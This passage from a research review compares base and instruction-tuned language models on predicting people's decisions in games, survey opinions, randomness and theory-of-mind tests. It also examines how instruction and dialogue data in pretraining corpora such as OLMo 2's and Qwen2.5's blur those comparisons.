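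Another possible reason base models predict the later rounds better is that they are good at continuing patterns. A person who cooperated in six rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma will probably cooperate in the seventh, and a model can predict that without understanding why. In Riemer and colleagues' experiment, the Llama 2 base models predicted a repetitive rock, paper, scissors partner better than the chat versions did.

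Copying can't explain the bargaining and negotiation results, though. Acceptance ends those games, so any earlier decision is a refusal, and a model that copied it would always predict another refusal. To do better, a model has to use the offers, the messages or the number of rounds. This doesn't show that the base models represented anything like resentment, since they could have learned only that low offers and long disputes tend to end in certain ways.

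These results don't test tuned models at their best, because next-word scoring doesn't let a model reason in writing first, and the sample includes no leading commercial models. A current reasoning model that reasoned in writing about Bob before answering might predict him better than any of the 120 base models.

### Predicting opinions

In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could predict how answers to multiple-choice survey questions would be distributed within groups of Americans, such as people living in the South. Most of the work used base models, but one experiment compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version.

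The score is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far along the scale of answers, to turn the prediction into the real result. Lower is better. Suppose 50% of a group choose the first of three answers, 30% the second and 20% the third, and neighbouring answers are one step apart. A prediction that splits the group evenly across the three answers scores 0.30. A prediction that everybody will choose the first answer scores 0.70, even though that answer is the most popular. A model that ignores disagreement within a group therefore gets a worse score.

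| Prediction | Pew Research Center questions | General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess across all answers | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base, after training on survey results | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Chat, after training on survey results | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| A fresh sample of the same people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The chat model did far worse than an even guess because it often put most of its probability on one answer, such as option A. At this size, the base model did better mostly because it spread its probability across the answers. It hardly beat the even guess, so its score is not evidence that it understood public opinion. Its predictions also failed to follow the differences between groups when Suh and colleagues changed the group named in the prompt.

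In the later rows, training on the results of 3,229 other survey questions nearly eliminated the gap on the Pew questions and narrowed it on the General Social Survey. The effect of chat tuning on the model's predictions was therefore largely reversible. The survey training could have uncovered knowledge that chat tuning had hidden, or it could have taught both versions the same new things. One pair of models from 2023 isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

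### Playing unpredictably

Preference training can also make a model's own behavior less varied. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had Llama 3.1 base models and four tuned versions play rock-paper-scissors and a hiding game. The opponent was a program that used each model's probabilities to find its most likely move and play the best response.

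Against that program, any preference for one move over another lowers a model's score. If a model plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the program plays paper. It wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, so the model's net score is −25. Only a model that chose all three moves equally often would break even. In the hiding game, the program searches whichever of the seven places the model is most likely to choose, and a hider that chose all seven equally often would have a net score of about 71.

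| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Rock, paper, scissors (net score) | Hiding game (net score) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full post-training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's Instruct version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The Tulu versions, made with a published post-training recipe, help to separate the stages. At this size, supervised fine-tuning had little effect on the first game and a large effect on the second, and the versions with preference training did worse at both. This fits the idea that preference training concentrates a model's output on a few favoured responses. The 8-billion-parameter models showed a similar but less clear pattern.

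These scores measure the models' own moves, not whether a model can predict anyone else's. A model can also become less random without becoming less like a person. Asked for a random number from 0 to 10, tuned models strongly favoured 7, as people tend to. They also avoided repeats in sequences of numbers, as people do, and in rock, paper, scissors they became more committed to a single move after a win or a tie. Some tuned models thus showed human biases more clearly than the base model did. But they lost variety, which a predictor needs to represent a population whose members choose differently.

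### Answers that tuned models hold back

A tuned model's caution can also hide what it has inferred. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) provides the clearest example, though its models are now old. It gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-70B and a large sample of people a set of tests. GPT-4 beat people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories, but both GPT models did badly at recognising a faux pas, in which somebody says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2-70B, otherwise the weakest of the three models, beat people on the faux pas test.

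To recognise a faux pas, one has to see that the listener is hurt and that the speaker didn't know the relevant fact. In follow-up tests, the researchers found that GPT-4 tended not to commit to whether the speaker knew, because this wasn't explicit in the story. When they asked which was more likely, that the speaker knew or didn't know, it answered well, so it had made the inference but didn't state it as fact. GPT-3.5-turbo's refusals to commit had similarly lowered its scores in Moghaddam and Honey's study. LLaMA2-70B's success came partly from a tendency to say that speakers were ignorant even when the story suggested otherwise. The comparison didn't include GPT-4's base version, so it can't show that tuning caused GPT-4 to avoid committing.

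Safety training has a more specific effect on what models will say about minds. Kim, Street and colleagues examined this effect in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), and the same group wrote a longer follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026). Both papers studied three small tuned models, Llama 3 8B and two versions of Gemma 2, and estimated what safety training had changed by comparing the models' answers with and without its influence.

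In the follow-up, the models rated the degree to which various things have minds, on a scale from 0 to 10. Safety training lowered their average rating of themselves from 4.8 to 2.2 and of animals from 5.6 to 4.0, but did not significantly change their ratings of humans. A sample of 500 people gave animals 6.3.

Scores on theory-of-mind tests stayed about level. In the follow-up, the differences were under two percentage points on both the stories Street and colleagues had used with PaLM and the nested-belief questions in Hi-ToM. The largest difference in the earlier paper was about four points, on Hi-ToM, and it wasn't significant either. Kim and colleagues add that the models they tried at the start of the project did get worse at theory-of-mind tasks when they stopped claiming to be conscious, but that this changed with newer releases. Whether a model can stop claiming to be conscious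 without getting worse at theory of mind may therefore depend on how developers train it.

Here too, tuning brings models closer to people's judgments in some cases and moves them further away in others. Tuned models gave chatbots an average rating of 2.4, close to people's 2.6, while models without the influence of safety training rated chatbots too highly. But the tuned models clearly underrated animal minds. A model that does this will probably misjudge how people feel about their pets, and false-belief stories would not reveal the error.

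### What a false-belief score leaves out

The base and tuned versions of OLMo 2 13B both scored 74.5% on the 192 passages of the false-belief task, but tuning lowered the correlation between the model's probabilities and people's moves in games. The correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.21 on the repeated matrix games and went from weakly positive to weakly negative in bargaining. Even when tuning raises a model's false-belief score, the model may not have become better at predicting people.

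The base models had no post-training, so their ability to predict people's decisions must come from pretraining. (Some had seen instruction data during mid-training, but that data is unlikely to have taught them when people reject an offer.) Pretraining therefore gives models some knowledge of how people behave that ordinary belief tests don't measure, and that a tuned model may not use even when a prompt asks for a prediction. To find out whether tuning removes this knowledge or only keeps the model from using it, researchers could train the base and tuned versions of a model on a few dozen decisions from a bargaining dataset and test them on the rest. If the tuned version matched the base version after so few examples, it had probably kept most of the knowledge.

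In these games, the model without assistant training usually predicted people's next moves better than the model with it. This suggests that developers who want to avoid modelling people may not achieve that by leaving out assistant training.

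## Dialogue and instruction data inside pretraining corpora

Researchers who compare base and tuned models use the base model to show what a model can learn from predicting human text. This is only roughly true for recent models. The web contains people's conversations and, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, chatbot transcripts. Developers also train models on instructions paired with answers, and on text written by tuned models, before post-training begins.

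### What went into OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5

The main pretraining data for OLMo 2 has no separate source of dialogue. Any conversations it contains are among its 3.7 trillion tokens of web pages, and Walsh and colleagues don't estimate how many there are. They document mid-training much better, reporting that the 7B model trained on a mixture of 50 billion tokens, and the 13B and 32B models on mixtures of 100 and 300 billion.

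| Source | 50B mixture (%) | 100B mixture (%) | 300B mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 47.2 | 50.2 | 51.9 |
| FLAN instructions | 16.6 | 16.7 | 11.3 |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Academic papers | 5.9 | 9.5 | 19.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 7.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Mathematics | 20.8 | 17.5 | 10.8 |

By the end of a 100-billion-token run, FLAN makes up only about 0.3% of all the data the 13B model has been trained on, but that is 57 million documents, about 60 times the number of prompts in the SFT stage that follows.

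Google's *The Flan Collection* (2023) presents FLAN as a resource for instruction tuning, first used in Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM. FLAN is also part of the data used to train the OLMo 2 base models. It includes prompts with worked examples, so OLMo 2 7B had already been trained on such prompts when it became one of the base models that answered belief questions well after seeing a few worked examples.

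Reader approval, instruction data and tuned models shaped the other sources. Ai2 kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it had at least five votes. Ai2 chose web pages with a classifier whose positive examples came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from a set of instruction-following demonstrations. Tuned models generated much of the mathematics, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, lists GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among them. The largest mathematics subset, 6.5 billion tokens, consists of problems that the Qwen model rewrote using two prompts, one of them called "Two Students". That subset, FLAN and Stack Exchange together make up nearly a third of the 50-billion-token mixture.

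Olmo 3's base training also included instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues report that 5.0% of its mid-training mixture was FLAN and 1.1% came from the Tulu 3 SFT dataset. Ai2 had used a version of the Tulu 3 dataset in OLMo 2's SFT stage, so similar examples count as post-training for OLMo 2 but as base training for Olmo 3.

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives no proportions, but it describes the use of tuned models throughout the preparation of 18 trillion pretraining tokens. The developers used instruct versions of Qwen2 to score the text for quality and sort it by subject. They also used two of these models to generate synthetic data, mainly on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and filtered it with reward models. Some information about preferred responses may therefore have reached the base model before any preference training. However, the developers reduced the share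 of social media and entertainment, so the corpus probably contained proportionally less human conversation than an unfiltered sample of the web.

### Base models that refuse requests

Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, so refusals are a convenient sign of assistant-like behaviour in a base model. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and chat models refused 90%, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat tuning reinforced a mechanism that the base model already had. The measured difference between base and chat models on harmful requests is 42 percentage points, so attributing the full 90% to tuning would overstate its effect.

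Chatbot transcripts may explain some of these refusals, but not all. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused some requests, and Pythia 12B refused 13%. The prompts labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, and assistants in ordinary writing sometimes turn people down. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, Pythia refused every harmful request, though often incoherently. A base model can therefore act like an assistant without being trained on any chatbot's output.

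### The effect on the comparison

Comparing a matched pair of base and tuned models measures only the gain from post-training. It misses any gain from mid-training, even if some of that gain came from the same kind of data that post-training uses. On grade-school mathematics, OLMo 2 7B scored 24.1% after the main pretraining stage, 67.5% after mid-training, as a finished base model, and 85.1% after post-training. The comparison therefore captures only 17.6 of the 61 points gained after the main pretraining stage. This is an extreme case, because Ai2 designed the mid-training data to improve mathematics.

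Mid-training can also teach a test format. OLMo 2 1B scored 26.9% on the knowledge test MMLU before mid-training, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and 44.3% afterwards. The model had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, so it seems unlikely that the 50 billion added in mid-training supplied most of the knowledge behind that gain.

FLAN may not account for much of the improvement, though. Walsh and colleagues mid-trained copies of the 7B model on different data mixtures. The main difference between two of the mixtures was that one included FLAN and Stack Exchange data, which made up about 7% of its tokens.

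| Test | Without instruction data (%) | With instruction data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice tasks | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| Tasks with written answers | 69.7 | 70.2 |
| MMLU | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| Grade-school mathematics (200 questions) | 52.0 | 46.5 |

The drop in mathematics is 11 questions, which could easily be chance. A copy trained on more of the original pretraining mixture also improved on the multiple-choice tasks, from 69.6% to 74.0%, apparently because the learning rate fell to zero during the run. On these tests, then, instruction data added little beyond the rest of mid-training.

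None of these tests measures belief, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no clear change in results on the 192 passages during mid-training either. Before mid-training began, OLMo 2 32B already responded strongly to what David saw. Instruction data therefore can't explain most of what base models do on these stories, at least when researchers score the next word.

The bias should be larger when researchers test a model with questions, because instruction data teaches a model to answer them. But the main comparisons that used questions involved PaLM, GPT-3, BLOOM and the first LLaMA, whose training text predates ChatGPT. The bias is most likely to affect newer results in which a base model succeeds after some prompting.

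The same bias can hide harm done by assistant training. Base models predicted people's decisions in bargaining games better than tuned models did. If instruction data had already shifted those base models towards the behaviour people expect of an assistant, the harm from assistant training would be greater than the comparison shows.

### Test stories in the training data

A model trained on a test and its answers may pass without the ability the test measures. When a base model is compared with its tuned version, test stories in the pretraining data can raise both models' scores, but test stories in the post-training data can raise only the tuned model's score.

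Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no copies of the 192 passages, but some of their checks were indirect. They dismissed sources such as code, mathematics, Wikipedia and academic papers as unlikely to contain the stories, and most of FLAN dates from 2021, before the stories existed. For the web text, they only looked up known links in the Common Crawl index. The seven pages they found lacked the stories because the crawler had not run the scripts that display them. They also searched for exact text in about 437,000 post-training examples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for Olmo 3.

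They say they are certain that the stories are absent from OLMo 2's training data, but their search doesn't support certainty because it didn't cover the full pretraining text and could have missed a copy at an address they didn't know about. Academic papers also sometimes print a sample story, as Rivière and colleagues do with the one about David and Marta's wine. Still, one or two leaked plots out of 12 couldn't produce the overall scores, and the most thorough search covered the data that could have given tuned models an unfair advantage.

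Similar stories are a bigger concern, because a search for exact text won't find them. *ToMChallenges* contains 30 variations of the Sally-Anne test with different names, places and objects, and Sarıtaş and colleagues list public data for many other tests, including ToMi, Hi-ToM and Kosinski's stories. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that the 192 passages closely follow the Sally-Anne format. A model could learn from such datasets to name the first location if a character was away and the second if the character was watching, without being able to apply the idea to anything else. Even true-belief controls may not detect this.

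The line between contamination and ordinary training data is also unclear, because if pretraining teaches models about belief, it does so through stories in which people are mistaken, and Sally-Anne is one such story. Finding out how much a model depends on these stories requires training another model without them.

### Experiments that change the text

Experiments that remove dialogue, fiction or mental-state language from pretraining data and then test belief reasoning are hard to find, and none of the groups that compared base and tuned models on belief stories ran one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call for pretraining on data that excludes standard false-belief stories. Trott, Taylor and colleagues suggest building proposed sources of human social reasoning, such as social interaction, into training. The closest existing result is probably an experiment in which Olmo 3 got worse at everyday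 social reasoning after being made to "unlearn" influential works of literature. That experiment altered a finished model instead of its pretraining data, and it didn't test false beliefs.

Training a model on only as much text as a child hears would take less compute, but it would probably reveal little with current methods. OLMo 2 7B needed at least 300 billion tokens, or roughly 270 billion words, to score stably above chance, which is more than 2,500 times what a ten-year-old has heard. The Pythia models scored at chance even with far more text than a child hears, so a model trained on a child's amount would probably do the same whatever the text contained, and removing dialogue couldn't lower its score. Failure at that scale would show that these models learn inefficiently from text, which Rivière and colleagues' results already suggest.

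A more practical first step would be to vary only mid-training. Researchers could start from OLMo 2 13B at the end of the main pretraining stage and train two copies on 100 billion tokens each, one with the instruction and dialogue data and the other with more web pages in its place. They would then give both copies the same post-training. Each mid-training run would take about 7.8 × 10^21 operations, less than 2% of the computation used to train the original base model, based on Walsh and colleagues' estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Comparing the copies would show how much the added data raises base scores and shrinks the apparent effect of tuning, but both copies would keep whatever the model had already learned from the web.

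For that, researchers would have to train several models from scratch on equal amounts of text, each with something different removed.

| Text removed | What a lower belief score would suggest |
|---|---|
| A random sample of the same size | General damage from losing varied text |
| Sally-Anne stories and descriptions of them | Reliance on the usual plot of the test |
| Dialogue | Conversations teach something that other text doesn't |
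| Fiction | Invented characters are an important source |
| Passages with words such as "think" and "know" | Explicit talk about minds is an important source |

The random removal is the baseline for the others. Researchers would need to test each model on the true-belief controls, factual questions, and a task about outdated photographs to distinguish a loss specific to beliefs from a general one. A model trained without the word "thinks" couldn't fairly be tested on passages ending in that word, so the passages ending in an action would matter most.

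Fiction and dialogue would be difficult to remove from OLMo 2's pretraining data. Neither has its own collection, so a classifier would have to find them among the web pages. A model can also learn something about belief from text that has no mental-state words. For example, "She opened the drawer for her keys and found only receipts" implies that she wrongly thought her keys were in the drawer.

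Even the small amount of text about what people think or want that a filter missed might be enough to teach a model to infer beliefs. In one of Walsh and colleagues' experiments, adding about 200 million tokens of mathematics data to a short training run raised the 7B model's score on their 200 mathematics questions from 28.5% to 61%. If a tenth of OLMo 2's web text described what people think or want, a filter that caught 99% of it would leave 3.7 billion tokens. The model would probably learn less from each of those tokens, because they would be scattered through pretraining, whereas the mathematics was concentrated at the end and resembled the test. Still, a modest reduction is unlikely to be a fair test of whether models need such text. Qwen2.5's developers reduced social media and entertainment text, and its 14B base model could still infer what a character believed.

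### Whether modelling people is avoidable

If belief scores stayed high after researchers removed dialogue, fiction and mental-state language from the pretraining data, models would seem to learn to track beliefs from text about almost any human activity. A developer who wanted an AI without models of humans would then need to restrict the text much more severely, perhaps to mathematics and science. If the scores fell to chance while the model still handled questions about plain facts and photographs, developers could avoid this part of modelling people, and the model's losses on other tasks would indicate how much capability they gave up to do so.

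A low score alone wouldn't show that the filtered model lacked theory-of-mind ability. The researchers should also fine-tune each model on a few hundred belief stories and test it on other kinds of belief story. If the filtered model matched the unfiltered one almost immediately, the filtering would have removed little more than practice with such stories, and anyone with access to the model's parameters could restore the ability. The researchers should also test whether the filtered model can predict people's decisions in games, since a model could fail stories about misplaced wine and still predict how people respond to a bad offer.
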